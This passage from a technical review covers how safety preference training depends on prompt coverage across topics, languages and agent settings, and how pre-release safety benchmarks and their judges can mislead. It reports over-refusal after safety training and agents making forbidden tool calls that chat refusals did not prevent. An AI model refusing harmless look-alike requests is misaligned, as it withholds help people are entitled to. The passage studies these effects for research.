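Chen and colleagues therefore recommend treating unfamiliar answers differently in online and offline training. Online training can be optimistic and try them to find out how good they are. Offline training can't test them, so it should be pessimistic and make answers outside the data less likely. In a DPO-style loss, this pessimism reduces to an extra term that rewards the model for giving answers from a trusted baseline, such as the chosen answers in the dataset. This is the same supervised term that kept refusals from falling in *Unintentional Unalignment*, and it offers no protection if the trusted answers are themselves harmful.

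## Which prompts the training set covers

Even a dataset with correct labels and well-chosen answers contains only a small sample of the prompts that users will send. Prompt coverage is how well that sample represents the full range. When a user sends a prompt unlike any in the training set, the model's answer depends on how well its training carries over. Training tends to carry over well to new topics, less reliably to new languages, and often poorly to tasks in which the model uses tools.

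### Five dimensions of coverage

A training set can have gaps along at least five dimensions:

- Harm category is the subject of the request, such as fraud, weapons or self-harm.
- Wording includes plain commands, questions, stories, misspelled messages and adversarial phrasing meant to get past a refusal.
- Language includes dialects and messages that mix languages.
- Length of conversation matters because a harmful request can come in the first message or after many harmless ones.
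- Setting is the difference between answering a person in chat and acting as an agent, a model that uses tools to fetch web pages, send messages or make payments.

Prompts vary on all five dimensions at once, so the combinations to cover multiply. Twenty harm categories, ten styles of wording, ten languages, three conversation lengths and two settings make 12,000 combinations. Five prompts for each would come to 60,000, more than twice the number of training pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. No developer covers every combination, so models must generalize to some extent from covered prompts to uncovered ones.

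A small gap in the training set's coverage can account for most of the remaining harm. Suppose 90% of the harmful requests a model receives fall in covered groups, where its harm rate is 1%, and 10% fall in uncovered groups, where the rate is 30%. The overall rate is then 0.9% + 3.0% = 3.9%, and about three quarters of the harmful outputs come from the uncovered groups. Halving the rate in those groups would lower the overall rate to 2.4%, whereas halving it in the covered groups would lower it only to 3.45%.

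Including a prompt in the training set does not guarantee that the model's answer to it will change. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), the report on a small Brazilian Portuguese model, describes three failed attempts to teach refusals with DPO. In one, the model learned to rank almost every training pair correctly, but the answers it generated did not change, even on four of the training prompts. The developers then turned to supervised fine-tuning on safe answers.

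### How developers build a set of safety prompts

Many safety datasets start from a taxonomy, a list of harm categories to fill with prompts. SafeEdit, a dataset that *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) uses for training, has nine categories, including privacy, bias and physical harm. A taxonomy makes it easy to spot a category with too few prompts, but it leaves out any harm its creators did not think of. It also doesn't ensure variety in wording or language. SafeEdit's creators collected 48 types of adversarial prompt, but only 15 appear in its training portion.

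People can write realistic and specific prompts, but their work is expensive, and a small team knows few languages and local forms of harm. Many datasets therefore rely on prompts written by language models. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) combined nine public sets into Egida, a dataset of 2,949 distinct prompts. About two thirds of the prompts come from machine-written sets and only 15% from sets written entirely by people. The rest come from collections that combine earlier sets.

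Generating prompts with a model takes more care for agents, because each request must be something the available tools can do. For *AgentAlign*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) started with 64 subcategories of harm and 240 short sequences of actions, such as a web search followed by a file download. They matched each action with several simulated tools and had a language model write requests that would use them. Other models then checked whether each request was harmful or harmless as intended and whether an agent could carry it out. A majority of three human reviewers accepted 93 of 100 sampled requests. The main weakness of this approach is that a generator with safety training may soften the worst requests or refuse to write them.

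Logs of real conversations contain the typing mistakes, mixed languages and long exchanges that invented prompts usually lack, but they contain few examples of rare and severe harms. If one message in a million asks for help with a biological weapon, a sample of 100,000 messages has about a 90% chance of containing no such request. Logs also come only from a product's existing users, so a company about to launch in a new country has no logs from there.

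After collecting prompts, developers remove duplicates so that a few popular requests do not dominate training. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues used MinHash, which estimates how much wording two texts share. It catches copies but misses paraphrases. If the similarity threshold is too low, it can also delete prompts that would teach a model useful distinctions. "How do I find a camera in a rented room?" and "How do I hide a camera in a rented room?" differ by one word, but a model should answer the first and refuse the second.

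Filtering the answers can also change which prompts the training set covers. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter used for a Japanese model. The developers sampled several answers to each safety prompt, and a judge model scored them from 1 to 5. They kept a prompt only if its best answer scored above 3 and at least one point higher than the worst. Like SafeDPO's rule for dropping pairs, this removes every prompt for which all the sampled answers were unsafe. They also dropped pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, which would exclude many pairs of a short refusal and a detailed harmful answer. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues kept the prompts that drew an unsafe answer from the model and took the safe answers from other models, so they did not lose prompts that the model itself failed to answer safely.

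### Topics and wordings left out of training

Egida directly tests transfer to new topics and wordings. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues combined the prompts with about 20 styles of adversarial wording, giving 61,830 in all. They trained on six broad topics, including cybercrime, violent crime and hate speech, and tested on three others: illegal weapons and substances, non-violent crime, and health. They also split the styles between training and testing, so the test combined new topics with new styles.

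One study ran DPO on four already safety-trained models (Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and Qwen 2.5 7B and 72B). Each was trained on its own set of 2,153 to 6,410 preference pairs. Harm rates on the held-out prompts fell by 10 to 30 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from the first 2,000 pairs, except in the smaller Qwen model, which kept improving at a roughly steady rate. Training cost about $3 for a small model and $20 for a large one.

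Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found that the number of training pairs mattered more than their variety. They trained models on one, two, four or six topics and on one to twelve adversarial styles. More variety sometimes lowered the harm rate, but not significantly.

The model family also made a large difference. Before the extra training, larger models were safer than smaller ones. After training on only 1,000 pairs, however, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was safer than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found nothing in the published descriptions of the two families to explain this. The number of pairs needed may therefore depend on the model.

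These results are good evidence that a little DPO can strengthen refusals well beyond its own prompts, but weaker evidence that a model can learn to refuse on topics it has never seen. Meta and Alibaba had probably covered weapons and fraud in their own safety training, so the held-out topics were new only to the DPO stage. The judge, Llama Guard 3, is another weakness. It agreed with human raters on about 78% of the answers they felt able to classify. It had also selected the safe answers for training, so the models may have learned some of its mistakes.

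Egida's results also support the explanation that wrong labels, more than unfamiliar answers, caused the high harm rates in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Egida's chosen answers came from other models too, but a classifier had checked that they were safe, and the rejected answers were unsafe.

Training on preference data that isn't about safety can also weaken refusals. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) describes DPO on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. In a model whose pretraining had ended with ordinary web text, refusals fell by 10.2 percentage points on harmful prompts from BeaverTails and by 15.5 points on the unsafe prompts from XSTest. They fell by only 1.6 points on AdvBench, a set of blunt harmful requests, so testing only on blunt requests would have missed most of the damage. Ending pretraining with safety-related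 text reduced the declines but did not prevent them.

### Selecting a varied subset

If transfer is strong, many of the pairs in a large safety dataset should be redundant. Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *DOG-DPO*, tested this by selecting 10,000 or 30,000 pairs from five public datasets with 259,000 pairs in total. Their method, also called DOG-DPO, represents each pair by the difference between the model's internal representations of the two answers:

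$$z = h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l)$$

It finds the main directions of these differences in the largest dataset and adds any further directions that appear in the other four. Each pair $i$ then gets a strength $q_i$, which measures how much it contributes along all these directions, and each two pairs get a similarity $K_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. The method builds the subset one pair at a time, mainly by looking for the pair that most increases the determinant of a matrix with the entries

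$$L_{ij} = q_i\, q_j\, K_{ij}$$

For two pairs of strength 1 with similarity $K_{12}$, the determinant is $1 - K_{12}^2$. It is 0.99 if the similarity is 0.1, but only 0.02 if the similarity is 0.99, so a near-copy of a pair already in the subset adds almost nothing.

The table gives average harm rates on four sets of harmful prompts, some of them adversarial.

| Training pairs | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma 3 1B |
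|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4% | 38.5% |
| 10,000, at random | 19.1% | 32.1% |
| 10,000, by strength alone | 9.2% | 27.3% |
| 10,000, by DOG-DPO | 4.4% | 23.5% |
| 30,000, at random | 18.9% | 30.8% |
| 30,000, by strength alone | 3.9% | 23.1% |
| 30,000, by DOG-DPO | 3.4% | 22.8% |
| All 259,000 | 2.3% | 25.6% |

On the Llama model, the selected 30,000 pairs, under 12% of the total, gave 95% of the improvement from the full data. A random subset of the same size gave only 28%. On the Gemma model, the selected subset did slightly better than the full data. Variety in the subset roughly halved the Llama model's harm rate with 10,000 pairs but made little difference with 30,000.

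Careful selection may matter less for larger models. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 30,000 randomly selected pairs cut its harm rate from 81.7% to 6.5% on one adversarial set and from 51% to 7% on another. DOG-DPO lowered these rates further, to 0.2% and 3.5%.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues measured variety in Egida by counting topics and styles of prompt, whereas DOG-DPO measures it by comparing the contrasts between answers. A subset can score well on DOG-DPO's measure and still contain no prompts about elder abuse, for example. The two results are therefore compatible, and a varied set of contrasts can be more useful than a long list of topics.

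Higher-quality pairs can also make up for a smaller training set. In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had a harm rate of 24% on adversarial prompts after DPO on 1,000 high-quality pairs, and 25% after DPO on 5,000 pairs from the full dataset.

### Transfer to other languages

The most encouraging result on transfer between languages is that training on English pairs also reduced toxic text in other languages. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) ran DPO on about 25,000 English pairs, each with a toxic and a harmless continuation of the same text, then sampled 25 continuations of each test prompt in 17 languages. The chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9% for mGPT, a small multilingual model, and from 64.2% to 20.1% for Llama 3 8B.

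Li and colleagues traced the effect to parts of the network that respond to toxic content in many languages. Training in English made those parts less active in the other languages too. In mGPT, the improvement was smallest in Hindi, Korean and Czech, perhaps because its internal representations of those languages are less similar to its representations of English. But avoiding insults is a different task from refusing a dangerous request, and Li and colleagues note that earlier studies of refusal found only limited transfer between languages.

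In a more recent experiment, *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali and measured harmful answers in those languages and six others. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MultiJail, a set of harmful requests translated into many languages. Nonsensical answers also counted as failures, but Qin and colleagues report that these were rare for this model.

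| Language | In the training data | Before | DPO | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | yes | 11.4% | 9.2% | 1.3% |
| Bengali | yes | 14.0% | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| Italian | no | 22.5% | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| Vietnamese | no | 13.7% | 4.8% | 1.6% |
| Korean | no | 17.5% | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| Thai | no | 10.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Javanese | no | 39.4% | 6.7% | 5.1% |
| Swahili | no | 69.5% | 53.3% | 4.1% |

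DPO transferred well to five of the six new languages but poorly to Swahili. On a second set of prompts, the failure rate in Swahili rose from 65.2% to 68.2%. Including a language in the training data did not guarantee success either, since Arabic improved much less than Korean.

Qwen3-8B benefited less from DPO. Its average failure rate over the ten languages fell only from 21.7% to 19.5%, and its rate in Javanese rose from 19.7% to 23.2%. In Swahili the rate stayed at 94.9%, but this is a poor measure of harm because the model often fails to write a valid answer in that language.

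The last column of the table shows that Llama 3 could refuse in Swahili without any training prompts in Swahili. In self-distillation, one copy of the model acts as the teacher and another as the student. The student is given only a request in, for example, Bengali. The teacher is also given the English version, with an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's, so the student learns to refuse in other languages as the model already does in English. The version in the table is an online method because the student keeps writing new answers during training. A version that trains on answers written by the teacher did almost as well in Swahili, at 6.0%.

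Measurements of the models' internals fit this account. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that harmful prompts in languages with little training text are only weakly connected to a model's English representation of harm, whether the prompts are translated literally or adapted to the local culture. That evidence is correlational, but *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) also tested an intervention. Models were safer to begin with in languages that shared more safety-related pathways with well-resourced languages, and they lost more of their safety in those languages when the researchers blocked the shared pathways.

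English is not always the best language to transfer safety from. *MPO* (2025) uses a model's behavior in its strongest language to guide preference training in other languages, and Qwen2.5 became safer with Chinese as the guide than with English.

### From chat to tools

An agent uses a tool by writing a tool call, a short structured command that software carries out. Most safety datasets consist of chat answers, so they contain few examples of how a model should respond when the harmful output would be a tool call.

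Many models that reliably refuse harmful requests in chat do not do so as agents. Zhang, Yin and colleagues compared refusal rates on AdvBench, a set of harmful chat requests, and AgentHarm, a set of 176 harmful tasks that require simulated tools. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash each refused about 90% or more of the chat requests, but only 18% and 9% of the agent tasks, respectively.

The two benchmarks contain different requests, so in *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote two matching versions of each request, one for ordinary chat and one with tools, such as a tool that changes a student's grade. They gave both versions to five open-weight models. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to a forbidden tool call when the model had tools. The lowest figure is for Command R 7B, which made a tool call for only 11% of the harmful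 requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. The versions with tools also mentioned the tools by name, so the change in wording may account for part of the gap.

Other comparisons found gaps of very different sizes. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found that image-reading models failed to refuse more often with tools, by an average of 5.7 percentage points. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) found no violations in chat but violation rates of up to 85% when models had tools for the same prompts. *Mind the GAP* (2026) reports that all six leading models it tested made forbidden tool calls, even when the system prompt stressed safety.

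These studies tested finished models, so they cannot show whether missing training prompts caused the failures. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested this more directly in *Before Retrieval Begins*. They fine-tuned seven open-weight models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. None of these requests involved tools. They then gave each model a web address, a tool for reading the page, and a harmful task that the page would help with.

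In three of the models, refusals carried over to tool use. The share of harmful requests that led to a tool call fell from 70% to 51% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 85% to 30% for Hermes 3 and from 90% to 28% for Mistral Nemo. All three still used the tool for at least 95% of harmless requests. Results for the other four were unclear because training also damaged their ordinary tool use, and two of them stopped using the tool even for harmless requests. Nawal and colleagues trained each model only once, and they used supervised fine-tuning, so DPO might give different results.

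The experiment also shows that a written refusal is a poor guide to what an agent does. Before the fine-tuning, a third of the tool calls for harmful requests came with a refusal in the same turn. An answer can also be harmful without a tool call. Mistral-7B used the tool for only 8% of the harmful requests, but it answered 60% of them harmfully from memory.

Training directly on agent tasks works better. After supervised fine-tuning on the AgentAlign data, the refusal rate on harmful AgentHarm tasks rose from 0% to 79.5% for Ministral 8B and from 21.6% to 85.8% for Qwen-2.5-7B.

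Harmful outputs can have causes other than missing training examples. According to *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused none of the harmful AgentHarm tasks when they ran as plain agents. Given a refusal tool and a prompt that made them reason about safety, they refused more than 90% without further training. They could evidently recognize most of the harmful tasks, but as plain agents they did not refuse them.

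### Does refusal generalize?

Some researchers argue that a model learns to refuse in general from a few examples, and others that refusal fails outside the training distribution. The first view has good support for harm categories, where training on 2,000 pairs improved behavior on topics outside the training set. It also has some support for wording, although attack success rates vary much more across adversarial styles than across topics. The second view has good support for tool use and for languages that the model knows poorly.

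Evidence on conversation length is more limited. Egida contains only single messages. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, DPO did not make the model any safer in adversarial conversations. Those conversations were designed to defeat refusals, so the result may be weak evidence about ordinary long ones.

A plausible explanation for this pattern is that refusing takes two steps, recognizing that a request is harmful and then declining it. A new topic in English chat changes neither step much. A request in Swahili makes the harm harder to recognize, and in an agent task the harmful output is a tool call rather than the kind of response the model learned to avoid. If this is right, a developer with a good set of English chat prompts would gain more from adding languages and agent tasks than from adding harm categories.

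### Harmless look-alike prompts

Refusals can also transfer to harmless prompts. If every prompt about hidden cameras in the training set calls for a refusal, the model can lower its loss by refusing anything that mentions hidden cameras, including a traveler's question about how to find one. Adding look-alike prompts, which use alarming words for a harmless purpose, prevents this. In a preference pair for such a prompt, the helpful answer is chosen and the refusal is rejected.

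Over-refusal can appear quickly when the training set has no harmless requests. Egida's training pairs contain only unsafe requests. After training on nearly 4,000 of these pairs, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model refused more than 20% of the prompts in OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. When Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a larger set of 50,000 examples, it refused up to 35% of OR-Bench and 70% of its hardest prompts. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model showed no such increase, even with 100,000 examples. *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes an extreme case in which DPO raised a model's safety score to 100% but lowered its accuracy on an over-refusal test to 52%.

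The AgentAlign data include harmless requests built from the same sequences of actions as the harmful ones, along with borderline cases such as authorized security testing and medical research. When Zhang, Yin and colleagues removed the harmless requests, Qwen-2.5-7B refused more harmless tasks, and its score on them fell from 64% to about 35%. When they removed the harmful requests instead, the model lost most of its ability to refuse.

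Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues mixed general preference data into Egida in several proportions, found that every mixture left the model less safe, and advise against adding safe data. This seems to contradict the case for adding safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, but their general data were not of that kind. A request for a poem does not help a model tell a dangerous question about cameras from an innocent one. They also judged the mixtures only by harm rates, not by over-refusal.

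Models can already distinguish a prompt's topic from its purpose to some extent, and training on look-alike prompts can build on that ability. Nawal and colleagues rewrote parts of 147 harmful requests while keeping the web address the same. Replacing the harmful action with a neutral one changed the share of requests that led to a tool call by 19 percentage points on average, while replacing the harmful topic changed it by 8. When the topic stayed the same but the task was protective or educational, six of the seven models used the tool almost every time.

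## What a safety evaluation before release can show

Before releasing a model, developers usually test it on a few hundred to several thousand prompts, and a judge decides which answers are harmful. If few or none are, the model passes. A developer who concludes from this that the model is safe enough to release is assuming four things:

- The test prompts resemble the ones that users will send.
- The judge classifies the answers correctly.
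- The sample is large enough to rule out an unacceptable harm rate.
- The released system is the same as the tested one.

None of these is ever entirely true. The conclusion also depends on a limit for acceptable harm, which testing cannot determine. A rate of harmful outputs that is tolerable for insults may be far too high for weapons instructions.

### AILuminate, a standard benchmark

AILuminate is a safety benchmark for general-purpose chatbots from MLCommons, a nonprofit association. Version 1.0, described in *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), covers 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, indiscriminate weapons, privacy, defamation and unqualified medical or financial advice. Each test item is a single prompt, to which the chatbot gives a single answer. Three contractors wrote the prompts and spread them evenly over the categories. MLCommons reports more than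 24,000 prompts per language, of which 12,000 are public for practice and 12,000 are private for the official test.

A group of language models judges the answers, and people check a small percentage of the verdicts. The grade depends on the share of answers that break the benchmark's rules, mostly on how that share compares with a reference rate. To set that rate, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and uses the worse of their scores. The table shows what the grades would mean if the reference rate were 2%, an invented figure. The last column counts the 15 systems in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, which lists results for English.

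| Grade | Violating answers | With a reference rate of 2% | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | at most 0.1% | at most 0.1% | 0 |
| Very Good | at most half the reference rate | up to 1% | 4 |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate | 1% to 3% | 8 |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate | 3% to 6% | 2 |
| Poor | at least 3 times the reference rate | 6% or more | 1 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemma 2 9B were among the systems graded Very Good, GPT-4o was graded Good, and OLMo 7B was graded Poor. All 15 systems date from 2024, so the grades don't show how safe today's leading models are. A grade of Good means only that a system does about as well as the reference models. If the reference models improve, an unchanged system can drop from Good to Fair.

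MLCommons has since tested 39 text models with adversarial versions of the prompts. Its *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports that 35 received a lower grade than on the ordinary prompts, and that the average safety score fell by 19.81 percentage points. Even on the ordinary prompts, no model was graded Excellent and three were graded Very Good, according to MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*. The published results don't name the models, so a buyer can't use them to choose one.

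AILuminate's grades count only violations, not over-refusal. A newer index, from Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), combines four public tests with an adversarial one and also measures whether models answer harmless requests.

### Do the test prompts resemble use?

The main reason to doubt that test prompts represent real requests is that people write them for testing. AILuminate contains no messages from real users and no long conversations, and its prompts and rules follow American English and American cultural norms. MLCommons explains that the prompt writers also aimed for clear-cut cases that are easy to judge. Real requests are often vague, and their purpose may become clear only after several messages.

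The overall harm rate also depends on the mix of topics, which differs between the evaluation and real use. Specialized advice makes up a twelfth of AILuminate's prompts, but at a clinic most of the risky requests might concern medical advice.

To estimate how often the released product will produce harmful outputs, the developer can weight each category's harmful-output rate by that category's share of the product's requests. It can estimate these shares from the logs of an earlier version or a small trial release. Weighting can't correct for unrealistic test prompts within a category, so the developer should also test the model on prompts sampled from those logs.

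A model may also have trained on the exact prompts in a test, which researchers call contamination. It may then refuse those prompts and still answer similar ones. Contamination often happens by accident. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that users paste benchmark questions into chatbots and that developers later train on the conversations. WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, overlaps with several safety tests.

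The overlap between test prompts and training data varies widely. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared 6,532 harmful prompts with the fine-tuning and DPO data of Tülu 3, an openly documented model, and dropped any prompt with more than half of its tokens in eight-token sequences that also appeared in a single training message. This check and some related cleaning removed 242 prompts (3.7%), nearly all from one set of adversarial prompts. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) audited a safety filter and found that 21.3% of the prompts in one test matched the filter's training data, compared with 3.2% in another and 0.4% in a third.

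Exact overlap has a limited effect on a harm rate. If a model never answers the overlapping prompts harmfully but has a 5% harm rate on the rest, an overlap of 3.7% lowers the measured rate to 4.8%, and an overlap of 21.3% lowers it to 3.9%. Similar topics and wordings may matter more, because they can affect every prompt in the test. *HARC* (2026) describes PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset behind many of the offline experiments, as sharing topics with common adversarial tests but no exact prompts. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that removing exact copies still leaves paraphrases and discussions of the test questions in the training data. For this reason, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that developers who report finding no contamination also state which method they used and what data they could search.

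Private prompts are the best protection against developers tuning a model to the benchmark. MLCommons keeps half of AILuminate's prompts secret and may exclude developers who tune a system to refuse the benchmark's topics. If a model does much better on the public prompts than on the private ones, its developer has probably trained on the public prompts or on something very close to them.

### Is the judge right?

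A judge can miss harmful answers and can flag harmless ones. Its sensitivity, $s$, is the share of harmful answers that it flags. Its specificity, $t$, is the share of harmless answers that it correctly leaves unflagged. If the true harm rate is $H$, the reported rate is

$$R = s\,H + (1-t)(1-H)$$

If a model's true harm rate is 1%, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity would report a rate of about 3.9%. Out of 10,000 answers, 100 are harmful, and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags 297 of the 9,900 harmless answers, so fewer than a quarter of the flagged answers are harmful. The same judge would report a rate of 3% for a model that gave no harmful answers.

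When harm is rare, false alarms distort the reported rate far more than missed harm does. Ghosh and colleagues tuned AILuminate's judges to miss as few violations as possible, which led to many false alarms. They argue that grading against a reference largely cancels the error, since the same judges score the reference models. This does not help with the top grade, Excellent, which has a fixed limit of 0.1%. If the judges wrongly flag even 0.2% of harmless answers, no system is likely to be graded Excellent, however safe it is.

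In some offline experiments, the judge flagged very few answers as harmful, such as 0.1% for iterative DPO. False alarms were therefore rare on those models' answers, but these rates don't show how many harmful answers the judge missed.

To measure how often safety judges miss harmful answers and flag harmless ones, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested four common judges on 100 answers that people had already labeled, half of them as harmful. They then had a language model rewrite the answers as stories without changing their substance. People who labeled the stories gave each one the same label as the original answer.

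| Judge | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers flagged | Harmful answers missed, as stories | Harmless answers flagged, as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's classifier | 12% | 22% | 36% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 10% | 70% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 12% | 2% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

Changing the style alone tripled the share of harmful answers that HarmBench's classifier missed. But the sample is small. WildGuard's 2% miss rate is one answer out of 50, so the true rate could easily be as high as 9%.

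Judges are also much less accurate on some kinds of answer than on others. In *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), language model judges were good at telling refusals from harmful answers, but they often scored an answer as harmful when it was empty or irrelevant, for example when it promised a step-by-step guide and then stopped. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges are better at recognizing explicit violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

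*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the worst results for automatic judges. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests to four open-weight models, both directly and with adversarial methods. They kept only the answers that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful. People labeled 6,642 of these and found 1,437 (22%) harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other judges did little better than chance. HarmBench's classifier correctly labeled 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to direct requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's. Combining the judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them were wrong.

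These figures are too pessimistic for an ordinary safety test. The study included only answers that the first judge had flagged, so it contained few plain refusals, which judges recognize easily. The study also can't show how much harm the first judge missed, because nobody labeled the answers it had passed.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

If the developer knows the judge's error rates, it can work backwards from the reported rate to the true one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect medical screening tests:

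$$H = \frac{R + t - 1}{s + t - 1}$$

In the example, this gives (0.0387 − 0.03)/0.87, which is the true rate of 1%. But the developer has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample of answers that both people and the judge have labeled. When harm is rare, small errors in these estimates greatly change the corrected rate. If the developer estimated the specificity at 98% instead of 97%, the corrected rate would be 2.1%. At 96%, the formula would give a negative number, which the developer would have to report as zero.

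Lee and colleagues therefore give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from the calibration set. For 10,000 test answers and a calibration set of 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful answers, the interval runs from 0% to about 2.2%. Nearly all of that width comes from the harmless calibration answers. They suggest labeling a small pilot sample first, then devoting the remaining effort to whichever kind of answer would narrow the interval most, which here is harmless answers.

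The correction also assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the calibration answers as on the test answers. The experiment with stories shows how a change of style can make this assumption false. Suppose two models each have a true harm rate of 1%, but the judge's specificity is 97% on the first model's answers and 95% on the second's, perhaps because the second model adds long warnings full of alarming words. The reported rates are 3.9% and 5.9%. Correcting both with the first model's calibration set gives 1% and 3.3%, so the second model looks three times as harmful as the first.

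*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports an error of this kind in real data, though its judges were checking the correctness of exam answers. Fiedler measures a judge's quality by $s + t - 1$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. When both models shared a calibration set, the correction ranked the worse model above the better one with high confidence. Fiedler advises labeling some answers from every model in a comparison and reporting the judge's quality separately for each.

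When harm is rare, a simpler remedy is to have people read every flagged answer and a random sample of the others. In the example, they would find 90 harmful answers among the 387 flagged ones. The other 9,613 answers include 10 harmful ones, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one harmful answer. The developer could then conclude that between 0.9% and about 1.4% of the 10,000 answers were harmful. This takes about 1,400 human labels, not many more than the 1,100 in the calibration set, and gives a much narrower range.

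Reviewers need to know the subject of the answers they read. Ghosh and colleagues describe a separate project in which psychiatric specialists reviewed answers about suicide and self-harm, because an average rater may not recognize some dangerous answers.

### Is the sample large enough?

Suppose the judge makes no mistakes and finds no harmful answers to 500 prompts. If the true harm rate is $H$, the probability of such a clean result is $(1-H)^{500}$. This falls to 5% when $H$ is about 0.6%, which is therefore the 95% upper bound. For $n$ prompts without a harmful answer, the bound is

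$$H_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Prompts, none answered harmfully | 95% upper bound | Harmful answers allowed per million comparable prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 12,000 | 0.025% | 250 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The upper bound on the rate of harmful answers applies to prompts like those in the test, which for most safety benchmarks are dangerous requests rather than all traffic. If a model gives no harmful answers on 500 test prompts, the bound is 0.6%, so a service that receives 50,000 such requests a day could still give 300 harmful answers a day. One harmful answer among the 500 would raise the bound to 0.9%.

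The bound for one topic is looser than the bound for a whole test because it is based on fewer prompts. AILuminate's private set has about 1,000 prompts per category, so even a perfect result on weapons leaves an upper bound of 0.3%. A system with that result would be graded Excellent, even though the bound is three times the limit for that grade.

A judge that misses harmful answers also raises the upper bound on their rate. If it catches 90% of them, a test of 500 prompts with nothing flagged gives a bound of about 0.67%. If it catches only half, as ShieldGemma did, the bound is 1.2%.

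The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent draws from the prompts in use, but many test sets are made larger by adding small variations on the same request. If 500 prompts consist of 50 requests, each in ten nearly identical wordings, and the model responds the same way to all ten, the upper bound is about 5.8%. In the checklist published with AILuminate, Ghosh and colleagues include this problem and suggest reporting the number of original requests as well as the total.

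### Sampling the same prompt many times

Most tests sample one answer per prompt, but a product may receive the same question thousands of times. If a harmful output has a probability of 0.1% per try, it has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 tries:

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

If 0.1% of a model's answers to a prompt are harmful, a test that samples one answer will miss the harm 99.9% of the time. Repeated sampling shows how the remaining harm is distributed over the prompts. It doesn't show that the model is less safe than a single-answer test suggests, because the harm rate per answer stays the same.

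For example, one model might have a 1% chance of answering any test prompt harmfully, while another always answers one prompt in 100 harmfully and the rest safely. Both have a harm rate of 1%, so a test with one answer per prompt can't distinguish them. With 100 answers per prompt, the first model gives at least one harmful answer to about 63% of the prompts, compared with 1% for the second. More training data might fix the second model's failures, which are limited to specific prompts, whereas the first model has a small tendency to answer harmfully whatever the prompt.

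Repeated sampling also increases the number of false alarms from the judge. A judge that wrongly flags 3% of harmless answers will flag at least one of 100 harmless answers 95% of the time. A test that counts a single flag as a failure on a prompt can therefore give a perfectly safe model a very high failure rate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers to a prompt before counting it as a failure.

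### Forecasting rare outputs from a small test

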